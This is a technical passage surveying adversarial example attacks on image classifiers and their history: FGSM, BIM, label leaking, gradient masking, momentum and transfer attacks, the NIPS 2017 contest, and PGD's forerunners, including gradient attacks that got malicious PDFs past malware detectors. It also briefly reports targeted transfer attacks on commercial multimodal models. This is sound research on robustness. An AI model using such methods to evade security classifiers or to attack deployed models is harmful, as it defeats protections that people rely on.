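Most of the gain in accuracy under this attack came from the first few adversarial images in each batch. At $\epsilon = 16$, accuracy was 29.7% with no adversarial images and 65.8% with four in each batch of 32. It was 75.4% with sixteen and 75.8% with a full batch, but the full batch lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78.2% to 76.3%, so sixteen was chosen as a compromise.

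### One step against twenty

The table gives top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with $\epsilon = 16$ for the attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step least-likely-class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The two least-likely-class attacks target the same class under the same limit, but one takes a single step of 16 and the other takes twenty steps of 1. After adversarial training, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.8 points, the twenty-step attack still fooled the model on almost every image. A researcher who tested only with the single-step attack would have concluded that the training had nearly solved the problem.

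At smaller limits, adversarial training helped slightly against the iterative least-likely-class attack. At $\epsilon = 2$, accuracy was 29.1% with adversarial training and 23.3% without it. Against BIM, adversarial training made the model a little worse at every limit tested. The BIM gap of 2.7 points is too large to be sampling error with 50,000 test images, but it could be a chance difference between two training runs.

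Tramèr and colleagues, who included Kurakin and Goodfellow, later examined the same trained model and found gradient masking. Training on one-step examples lowers the loss on those examples, which can happen in two ways. The loss can become low everywhere within the limit, as the defender wants, or it can curve so sharply near each image that the first gradient no longer points toward a damaging change. On the adversarially trained model, the one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, down from 19% on the ordinary model, and the cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger after training, so the loss had not simply gone flat.

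They also tested one-step examples made with the adversarially trained model on other networks. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples made with the ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% of those made with the adversarially trained version. Part of the trained model's apparent robustness therefore came from the attack producing weaker examples on it.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a model with plain FGSM, it classified the attacked images more accurately than the originals. They therefore avoided plain FGSM in training.

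| Attack in training and testing | Unaltered | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step least-likely-class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so accuracy under a competent attack should not exceed accuracy on unaltered images. But the model was about ten percentage points more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones.

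Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient with the true label, so the pattern of brighter and darker pixels depends on that label. Suppose a network's gradients produce one faint pattern whenever the label is "dog" and another whenever it is "cat". A network that learns to recognise these patterns can classify the attacked images correctly, including dogs that it would have mistaken for cats in the original photographs. The researchers counted a label as leaked when the model correctly classified the example made with the true label but misclassified a matching example made without it.

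The least-likely-class attack does not leak the label, because it takes its target from the model's own prediction. Iterative attacks do not leak the label either, even when they use the true one. Kurakin and colleagues presumed that the perturbations these attacks produce are more varied and so harder to recognise. Another reason is probably that, if the first small step towards the dog pattern lowers the loss, the next gradient points away from the pattern and the attack reverses direction. FGSM computes only one gradient, so it adds the full pattern.

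Label leaking also occurred in the 2014 MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, but it affected at most 79 of the 10,000 test images. FGSM caused far more errors than that, which hid the effect.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended that testers replace the true label with the class the model predicts, but this worked poorly for training. A model trained on FGSM examples made with predicted labels reached only 40.0% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at $\epsilon = 16$, compared with 36.7% for a model without adversarial training and 72.2% for one trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack. Training on random noise did not help.

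### The attempt to train on iterative examples

Kurakin and colleagues also tried including iterative examples in the training batches. They reported in three sentences, without figures, that this training required a lot of computation, gave no robustness, and significantly lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio suggested that much larger models might be needed for robustness to a class of inputs as large as iterative adversarial examples. To test the effect of size, they multiplied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3 by factors from 0.5 to 2 and measured the ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy on unaltered images. For models trained on one-step examples, this ratio rose steadily with size under one-step attacks and approached 1 at double width. Under iterative attacks it also tended to rise, but stayed far from 1. These results support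 the suggestion only indirectly, because none of the models compared had been trained on iterative examples.

Changing the activation function, the non-linear operation after each layer, also failed to make the network robust to iterative attacks. The best replacement raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack from 30.2% to 47.0% at $\epsilon = 2$, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at $\epsilon = 16$.

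Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the year after this failure, and others later made it work on ImageNet.

### Which examples carry over to other models

Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless saw some good news for defenders in their results on transfer attacks. They used one Inception v3 to make adversarial versions of 1,000 images at $\epsilon = 16$, then tested them on an Inception v4 and a second Inception v3 that had started from different random weights. The transfer rate is the share of images that the other model also gets wrong, counting only those that the source model got right before the attack and wrong after it.

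| Attack | Error, source model | Error, second v3 | Error, v4 | Transfer rate, second v3 | Transfer rate, v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 45% | 56% | 47% |
| BIM | 78% | 51% | 42% | 46% | 33% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100% | 32% | 27% | 13% | 9% |

The least-likely-class attack made the source model misclassify every image, but it raised a second Inception v3's error to only 32%, compared with about 22% on unaltered images. FGSM, the weakest attack on the source model, had the highest transfer rate. When every image was altered, however, the second model's error was nearly the same with FGSM (52%) as with BIM (51%).

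Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the exact weights of the source model. They concluded that the attacks that defeated their trained model were also the least likely to transfer, which gave the model some indirect protection against an attacker who did not have its weights.

Tramèr and colleagues soon contradicted this conclusion by attacking the trained model with one-step examples from other networks. The model misclassified 26.6% of the examples made with its own gradients but 36.3% of those made on Inception v4. For a different set of source models and attacks, the worst error was 40.8%. The training had protected the model from one-step attacks that used its own misleading gradient, but an attacker could avoid that gradient by using another network's.

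The claim that iterative examples transfer poorly also fails on some data. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained pairs of small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked one with examples made on the other at $\epsilon = 16$, twice the usual limit for that dataset. When neither network was defended, BIM examples reduced accuracy to 2.7% and FGSM examples to 16.2%. When both were trained with the 2016 method, BIM reduced accuracy to 28.5% and FGSM to 82.7%. One-step examples lowered accuracy more than iterative ones only when they were made on a defended network and used against an undefended one.

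Na and colleagues concluded that iterative examples transfer well between networks trained in the same way. Shared training cannot be the whole explanation, because the two Inception v3 models of 2016 were also trained in the same way. The smaller images and networks may matter, but the experiment did not separate these factors.

### Adding momentum

Iterative attacks became the better choice for transfer on ImageNet too, once researchers changed how they chose the direction of each step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes FGSM as underfitting the source model because it relies on a single linear approximation, and BIM as overfitting it because it climbs greedily to a nearby local maximum that another model may not have.

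Their remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), keeps a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The running total of gradients starts at zero. At each step, the attacker multiplies the total by a decay factor $\mu$, then adds the new gradient divided by the sum of its absolute values. This division keeps a step with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. With $\mu = 0$ the method is BIM, and with $\mu = 1$ the total is the sum of all the normalized gradients so far. The step size is $\epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$.

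Suppose the rescaled gradients for one pixel over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1, in some small unit. BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it began. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals of the gradients are 3, 2, 4 and 3, all positive, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up four times, to the limit.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly. They generated the adversarial examples on Inception v3 with $\epsilon = 16$, ten steps and $\mu = 1$. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

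| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

MI-FGSM was as strong as BIM on the source model and at least twice as successful on the other three models. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, BIM's success on the other models fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

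Dong and colleagues found that successive steps of MI-FGSM pointed in more similar directions than those of BIM, and argued that this consistency helps the attack get past maxima specific to one model. They also suggested a simpler explanation, that consistent steps push more pixels to their limits and so change the image more in total under the same per-pixel limit. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

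Attacking several source models at once helped at least as much. Dong and colleagues averaged the class scores of three networks, attacked the combination and tested the resulting images on a fourth. When the fourth was Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, BIM on 72.1% and MI-FGSM on 87.9%. So BIM transferred much better than FGSM even without momentum, as long as it could not overfit to a single network.

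In ensemble adversarial training, a newer defence, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the one-step training examples from other, fixed networks, so that the model in training could not weaken them. For an Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the worst error under their transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. White-box iterative attacks still defeated such models. Dong and colleagues also attacked three of them with examples made on six other networks, and MI-FGSM succeeded on 23.3% to 40.3% of images, about twice as often as BIM.

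### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a public contest that Google Brain, Google's AI research group, organised for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. Teams entered untargeted attacks, targeted attacks or defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new, secret images. They set the perturbation limit for each batch of 100 images at 4, 8, 12 or 16. Attackers could not query the defences, so the contest tested transfer. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

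A team from Tsinghua University that included Dong won both attack tracks with momentum attacks and the defence track with a network that removed adversarial noise. Its untargeted attack, ten steps of MI-FGSM against eight models at once, fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for FGSM, the organisers' best baseline. In the targeted track, the team scored 40.2%, against 20.0% for a 20-step iterative baseline. The team had not seen targeted examples transfer between models, so it attacked several widely used models directly.

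An attack could score highly without momentum. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, ran iterated FGSM against an ensemble and, in the untargeted attack, averaged gradients over randomly distorted copies of the image. The untargeted attack scored 77.7%, half a point behind the winner. Its lowest success rate against any defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for the winner.

The contest also showed how quickly a defence can fall in the rankings once attackers have the model. An Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training won the first development round with a score of 95.3%, and Tramèr and colleagues then released it publicly. In the final round, the organisers' baseline of the same kind scored 77.3% and ranked 56th. Even the winning defence, which averaged 95.3%, classified only 11.8% of images correctly under the most effective attack against it.

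### Transfer since 2017

The ranking from 2017 still holds on newer networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) made examples on a ResNet-50 at $\epsilon = 16$ with ten steps and tested them on other networks and five defences. The networks included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Average success was 30.3% for FGSM, 27.7% for BIM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. These averages include the ResNet-50 itself, which raises the iterative attacks' averages more than FGSM's. Without it, the averages are about 29%, 22% and 33%.

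Plain momentum is now a weak method. The best attack in the benchmark, which computes gradients under many random transformations and small perturbations, averaged 91.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did no better than older ones left out of the original comparisons, so claims of improvement need checking against a common benchmark.

The 10-step setting is also still in use. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses it with 1,000 images from the 2017 contest. It suits momentum attacks, which lose transferability if they run longer. Dong and colleagues could not have seen this because they tested no more than 10 steps. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) therefore gives momentum attacks 10 steps and most others 200, on the grounds that stopping at 10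 understates what many attacks can do.

Some current attacks need hundreds of steps to transfer well. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests targeted attacks on six commercial models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4, with 100 image pairs per model. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. These results are evidence that more steps don't always make an example transfer less well, but they are weak evidence about BIM because the attack works on a model's internal features instead of a classifier's loss.

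## Earlier uses of projection and random starting points

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues presented it in June 2017, starts at a random point and takes repeated gradient steps, with a projection after each one. Other researchers had already published the projection and the random start, though for different purposes and never in the same attack.

### Gradient descent against a malware detector

The projection step goes back at least to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, a conference paper from 2013 whose preprint is dated 2017. Its subject is security software, such as spam filters and malware detectors, where someone has a reason to fool the classifier. The classifier gives an input $x$ a score $g(x)$ and flags it as malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts with a malicious input $x_0$ and solves

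$$\min_x \ g(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}.$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance that suits the application, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance the attacker may move the input. Lowering the score of a malicious input raises the loss for its true class, so this is the same kind of problem that FGSM, BIM and PGD try to solve.

The attack has five steps:

1. Start at $x_0$.
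2. Compute the gradient of the score and rescale it to length one.
3. Move a distance $t$, the step size, against the gradient.
4. If the new point is farther than $d_{\max}$ from $x_0$, project it onto the boundary of the allowed region.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the last step barely lowered the score.

With Euclidean distance and $d_{\max} = 5$, a step that ends 10 away from $x_0$ overshoots by a factor of two, and the projection halves the whole change. (The stopping rule as printed would end the attack after its first successful step, because it subtracts the old score from the new one. It must mean the reverse.)

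Biggio and colleagues saw a danger in following the score alone. A classifier's training data pins down its score only near that data. Gradient descent can carry the input into regions with no training examples, where the score may be flat or arbitrary. They therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate inputs:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

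The sum runs over $n$ legitimate examples $x_i$. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to an example, $h$ sets how close it has to be, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to this resemblance. PGD has no equivalent of this term, which they called the mimicry term after an older trick of disguising malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

### Digits and PDF files

As an example, they altered an MNIST 3 so that a linear support vector machine, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, would classify it as a 7. The pixel changes could add up to at most 5,000 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 6 per pixel if spread evenly. Each of the 500 steps used 10 levels, so the attack reached the limit only at the last step and the projection never changed the image. Without the mimicry term, the final image was misclassified but barely resembled a 7. With $\lambda = 10$,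 it looked like a blend of the two digits.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Each detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. $d_{\max}$ was the number of keywords added. Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed.

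Five to ten added keywords were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. A version with a curved decision boundary held out longer. Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to a weakness of the attack. The networks' output passes through a logistic function, whose slope is $g(1-g)$. That is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, and about 0.001 when the output is 0.999. On such a flat stretch a step hardly lowers the score, and the attack stops after a few iterations. With the mimicry term switched on, the attack had a direction to follow again and many more files got through. (Against the linear classifier the term made the attack less efficient, since the direct route already worked.)

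They also attacked detectors whose weights they treated as unknown. They trained a substitute on 100 files, a fifth of the original training set, using the detector's predictions as labels, and computed the attack on the substitute. This early transfer attack worked almost as well as the attack with known weights.

The 2013 attack therefore had a fixed limit on the perturbation, repeated gradient steps and a projection. It always started from the unaltered input, and it used the gradient itself, whereas BIM and the usual L-infinity form of PGD use only its sign. Biggio and colleagues briefly mentioned adding attack samples to the training set as a possible defence.

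### Who was first

Biggio and Roli, who were among the 2013 paper's co-authors, later argued for their own priority. *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces the study of attacks on machine learning to work on spam filters from 2004, rather than to work on deep networks in 2014. Their account of the 2013 attack starts with a PDF malware detector by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov. The pair's most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a detector with a curved boundary, and they credited the curved boundary for its robustness. Biggio's group suspected that the attack failed because it was suited to linear classifiers. They followed the gradient instead, since it shows which features matter most to any differentiable classifier, linear or not. Šrndić and Laskov were also co-authors of the resulting paper.

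Biggio and Roli describe the work of Szegedy and colleagues as a parallel discovery that began with a different question. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and were surprised at how small a change to an input could cause an error. Biggio and Roli also write that other researchers "independently re-discovered" iterative attacks with projected gradients, a method already in use against other classifiers.

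The claim is sound for the projection step, which the 2013 algorithm contains explicitly, but it doesn't extend to the random start. They also wrongly describe the 2013 digit images as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms. The 2013 paper used a linear classifier for the digits, and its nonlinear targets were the PDF detectors.

Biggio and Roli also object to requiring an adversarial example to be as close as possible to the original. They argue that someone testing a system's security should fix a limit on the distance and look for the most confident mistake within it. Mądry and colleagues similarly fix the limit and maximize the loss.

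### Keeping pixels in range

A month after the BIM paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks that look for the smallest change to an image that makes the network assign it a chosen wrong class. The attacks set no limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change, but every pixel must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. Carlini and Wagner considered three ways to ensure this and called one of them projected gradient descent.

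In their sense, projected gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient step and then clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. They objected that this works badly with optimisers that have more complicated updates, such as those with momentum, because the clip changes the image without the optimiser accounting for it. Suppose an optimiser keeps a velocity for each pixel, multiplies it by 0.9 at every step and adds the latest push. If a fully white pixel gets a push of +1 for ten steps, the clip holds it at white while its velocity climbs to about 6.5. If the push then changes to −1, the velocity turns negative only on the fifth step, and until then the pixel stays white although it should be getting darker.

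Plain BIM and PGD have no such memory, so the objection does not apply to them. It applies only weakly to MI-FGSM, the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues. The steps of MI-FGSM add up to at most $\epsilon$, so clipping occurs only at the ends of the pixel range.

Their second option, clipped gradient descent, lets the optimiser move a pixel freely and clips only the copy that goes into the network. The optimiser's record of the pixel's position is then always correct. But if a pixel drifts to 1.3, the network still receives 1, so a small change to the pixel has no effect on the loss. The zero gradient gives the optimiser no signal to bring the pixel back, even if a darker pixel would now be better.

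Carlini and Wagner settled on a change of variables. They write each pixel of the altered image as

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$$

and optimise $w_i$, which may take any value. The function $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1 and nothing ever needs clipping. They could then use Adam, a popular optimiser with momentum.

They avoided projection for the per-pixel limit as well. Their L-infinity attack adds a penalty for every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the pixels get below it. A later revision of the paper compares this attack with BIM, trying a range of limits for BIM to find the smallest that worked. With randomly chosen target classes, the average change needed on CIFAR-10 was 0.013 for their attack and 0.014 for BIM, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST the averages were 0.16 and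 0.19. BIM's simple steps and clipping therefore gave an attacker most of the benefit, and BIM ran about ten times faster.

The paper used the phrase "projected gradient descent" ten months before Mądry and colleagues made it the name of an attack. Carlini and Wagner meant a way to keep pixel values within the valid range, and they did not choose it for their own attacks.

### Several starting points

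Carlini and Wagner's attack for Euclidean distance runs gradient descent from several random points near the original image, because gradient descent can end in a local minimum. Each run takes a fixed number of steps. They draw the starting points uniformly from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. For example, if the first run finds an adversarial example at a distance of 2, the next run starts at a random point within 2 of the original. If that run finds one at 1.6, the following run starts within 1.6.

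The first version of the paper reports that using multiple starts reduced the size of the change by 12% on average. This modest gain was measured on networks not trained to resist attack, where a single run already succeeded almost every time. The procedure is close to PGD with restarts, except that the ball shrinks as the attack improves, and each run searches for an adversarial image closer to the original instead of maximizing the loss within a fixed distance.

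### Gradient masking

Random starts mattered more for defended models because of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues describe gradient masking as a defence that leaves a model's decision boundaries mostly unchanged but damages the gradient an attacker relies on.

The gradient may vanish, as it often does under defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trains a network with its class scores divided by a constant $T$ and then runs the network without the division. During training, the network compensates by making its scores about $T$ times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the scores at 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled with $T = 100$. With scores that large, the gradient often rounds to zero, as it did for the ballot-paper network. Their own attacks use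 the scores before the softmax function, and succeeded on every image they tried. Restoring the division by $T$ repaired the older L-BFGS attack but not FGSM, for reasons they could not explain.

Adversarial training with FGSM instead leaves a gradient that misleads the attacker, as in the Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues showed why with a picture of the loss around a single MNIST image. Their network had trained on FGSM examples at $\epsilon = 0.3$. They computed two gradients at the image, $g_1$ from this network and $g_2$ from a separate, undefended one, and plotted the first network's loss at the points

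$$x + \epsilon_1 \operatorname{sign}(g_1) + \epsilon_2 \operatorname{sign}(g_2).$$

Over the full range up to 0.3, the loss hardly changed along the network's own gradient, while following the other network's gradient led to a misclassified image. Very close to the original image, the loss instead rose sharply along the network's own gradient, which is why that gradient pointed in that direction.

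The plot shows one image, which they chose because the other network's FGSM example fooled the defended one, so it only illustrates the effect. The error rates also support it, since the defended network misclassified 3.6% of FGSM examples made with its own gradient and 18.2% of those made with the undefended network's. Kurakin and colleagues had also noticed that FGSM sometimes succeeds more often with a smaller $\epsilon$, which fits a loss that rises briefly and then falls.

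A single pixel can show the same pattern. Let $u$ be its change, let $\epsilon$ be 4, and let the loss be $2 - u$ when $u$ is below −0.5, $3 + u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and $4 - u$ above 0.5. The loss generally rises as $u$ falls, reaching its maximum of 6 at $u = -4$, but the slope has the opposite sign between −0.5 and 0.5. Because the slope at $u = 0$ is +1, FGSM moves to $u = 4$ and lowers the loss from 3 to 0. BIM with a step of 1 moves to $u = 1$, where the slope is −1, then returns to 0 and keeps alternating between the two points, never exceeding a loss of 3.

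### A random step before the gradient step

Tramèr and colleagues proposed leaving the misleading neighbourhood before computing the gradient. They first called the attack RAND+FGSM and later R+FGSM. It has two steps:

$$x' = x + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ means an independent random number for each pixel, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The attacker uses only the sign of each number, so each pixel moves up or down by $\alpha$ with equal probability. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new point and takes an FGSM step of size $\epsilon - \alpha$. Together the two steps change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, so the result only needs clipping to the valid pixel range. Like FGSM, the attack computes one gradient.

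In the one-pixel example with $\alpha = 2$, the coin flip moves $u$ to 2 or −2. The slope is −1 at both points, so the second step lowers $u$ by 2, to 0 or −4, where the loss is 3 or 6 respectively.

The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified, as reported in the May 2017 version of the paper. The MNIST attacks used $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The ImageNet attacks used $\epsilon = 16/256$ and $\alpha = 8/256$ and targeted the least likely class.

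| Network | Training | FGSM | R+FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network A | ordinary | 71.4% | 75.3% |
| MNIST network A | adversarial, FGSM | 3.6% | 34.1% |
| MNIST network B | ordinary | 84.6% | 86.2% |
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| Inception v3 | adversarial, one-step | 26.8% | 64.3% |
| Inception v4 | ordinary | 60.2% | 70.3% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 comes from Kurakin and colleagues. Its error more than doubled under R+FGSM, although the attack used half of $\epsilon$ for a step with random signs. With $\alpha$ at half of $\epsilon$, a pixel returns to its original value if its random step and gradient step have opposite signs, so R+FGSM leaves roughly half the pixels unchanged.

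If the loss were close to linear within the limit, R+FGSM would be weaker than FGSM, because the random step would leave the loss about where it was and the gradient step would gain only half of what FGSM gains. R+FGSM can be stronger only if the gradient at the random point is a much better guide than the gradient at the original image. The shorter gradient step does not explain R+FGSM's advantage, since Tramèr and colleagues found that FGSM with a limit of $\epsilon - \alpha$ was weaker than with $\epsilon$ on every model.

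A later revision of the paper includes a sharper test, which compares R+FGSM with a two-step iterative attack that takes a gradient step of $\epsilon/2$, recomputes the gradient and takes another. The attacks differ only in the first step, where R+FGSM chooses signs at random instead of following the gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the error was 64.8% with the random first step and 58.3% with the gradient step. When a correctly computed gradient does worse than random signs, it is a clear symptom of masking, because it means that the gradient at the original input misleads the attacker. On an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the gradient step did better, as it usually does, with an error of 41.6% against 37.5% for the random step, so masking there was weaker or of a kind that a second gradient step could overcome.

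R+FGSM also beat FGSM on all the undefended models in the table, by up to ten points. Tramèr and colleagues took this to mean that the loss is less smooth close to the data for any network, not only for an adversarially trained one. R+FGSM was weaker than FGSM as a transfer attack. Among examples made on Inception v4, those from R+FGSM fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 model 30.8% of the time, and those from FGSM 36.5%.

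R+FGSM is closer to PGD than the other two forerunners in that it starts from a random point within a fixed per-pixel limit and computes the gradient there. But it takes only one gradient step, and its starting points are the corners of a smaller box, whereas Mądry and colleagues draw theirs uniformly from the whole L-infinity ball. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training on R+FGSM examples with MNIST made the network no more robust to R+FGSM or FGSM. Training with one step from a random start did succeed a few years later, with a different choice of starting point and step size.

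## Projected gradient descent with a random start, 2017

In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues published PGD mainly as a way to train networks that resist attack. During training, PGD searches for the most damaging allowed version of each image.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images as they are. Mądry and colleagues instead counted the highest loss anywhere in each image's allowed set:

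$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

Here $S(x)$ is the allowed set around the image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their true classes. The attacker solves the inner maximum with the weights fixed. The defender solves the outer minimum, looking for weights that keep the loss low even under the best attack.

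Mądry and colleagues traced problems of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s. Two earlier papers on adversarial training had considered versions of the problem, but only with one-step attacks. The formula also covers adversarial training on FGSM examples, which solves the problem using a linear approximation of the loss.

If the inner maximum for an image is below about 0.69, no allowed change can fool the model. PGD cannot prove that the maximum is this low, because it only measures the loss at the points it visits.

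Lowering $\rho$ requires its gradient with respect to the weights. Mądry and colleagues run the attack, compute the ordinary weight gradient at the point where the attack ends, and step against it. Danskin's theorem supports this. If the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights and a single point attains the maximum, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the loss at that point. Deep networks often don't meet the first condition, because common components such as ReLU units have kinks, and PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will almost never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region. They also claim that the method works when several points tie for the maximum, but their proof of this is wrong. Suppose two images in the set have losses $1 + \theta$ and $1 - \theta$, and the weight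 $\theta$ is 0. The worst loss is $1 + |\theta|$, so a step against either gradient raises it. Their experiments are better evidence, since the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The attack

Mądry and colleagues describe the attack in a formula and some prose. Written out in full, it is:

```
worst = x
for each random start:
    x' = x + a uniform random number from [-ε, ε] for each pixel
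    x' = projection of x' onto S
    repeat k times:
        g  = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
        x' = x' + α · sign(g)
        x' = projection of x' onto S
    if L(θ, x', y) > L(θ, worst, y):
        worst = x'
return worst
```

A single PGD run that starts at $x' = x$ is BIM. Mądry and colleagues explained that they used the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose.

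Madry and colleagues do not claim the multi-step attack as their own. They call the multi-step variant of FGSM "essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss function" and cite *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. (Descending on the negative loss is the same as climbing on the loss, which is why an attack that increases the loss has "descent" in its name.) That passage does not mention a random start, so it applies the name PGD to what Kurakin and colleagues had called BIM. The random start appears later in the paper, in the descriptions of the experiments.

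The formula they print is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. As printed, it evaluates the gradient at the original image $x$ in every step. Each pixel would then keep moving in the same direction until it reached its limit, and with enough steps the attack would end exactly where FGSM does. The gradient must be the one at $x^t$, the current image. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, prints the formula that way. His study of small networks also shows a typical present-day setting: 20 steps of $\epsilon/4$ from a random start, three runs per image, and the worst result kept.

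### One pixel with two peaks

Suppose one pixel can change by any amount $u$ from −4 to 4, and the loss consists of straight lines joining the $(u, \text{loss})$ points (−4, 2), (−3, 3), (−0.5, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 0). The loss has a low peak of 1 at $u = 1$ and a high peak of 3 at $u = -3$, with a valley between them at $u = -0.5$.

The original image is at $u = 0$, on the slope that leads up to the low peak. The table shows where each attack goes, with a step size of 0.4 for BIM and PGD.

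| Attack | Start | Where it ends | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| BIM | 0 | alternates between 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.87 or 0.93 |
| PGD | 2 | alternates between 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.87 or 0.93 |
| PGD | −2 | alternates between −2.8 and −3.2 | 2.76 or 2.80 |

More steps don't help BIM because it has already settled around the low peak. A smaller step size would only bring it closer to a loss of 1.

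PGD reaches the high peak from any start between −4 and −0.5. That stretch covers 3.5 of the interval's 8 units, so a uniform random start leads to the high peak with probability 3.5/8, or about 44%. The probability that ten independent starts all miss it is $(4.5/8)^{10}$, or about 0.3%.

A single random start can also do worse than BIM. If the original image is on the slope to the high peak, BIM finds that peak every time, but a random start sometimes misses it. Randomness helps reliably only with repeated starts, because the attacker keeps the best result.

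The example makes restarts look more effective than they may be on real images, because nearly half of all starting points lead to the high peak. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the starting points that lead to its highest peak may fill only a tiny part of the box. If they fill 1% of the box, ten random starts have about a 10% chance of finding the peak.

### Evidence from restarts

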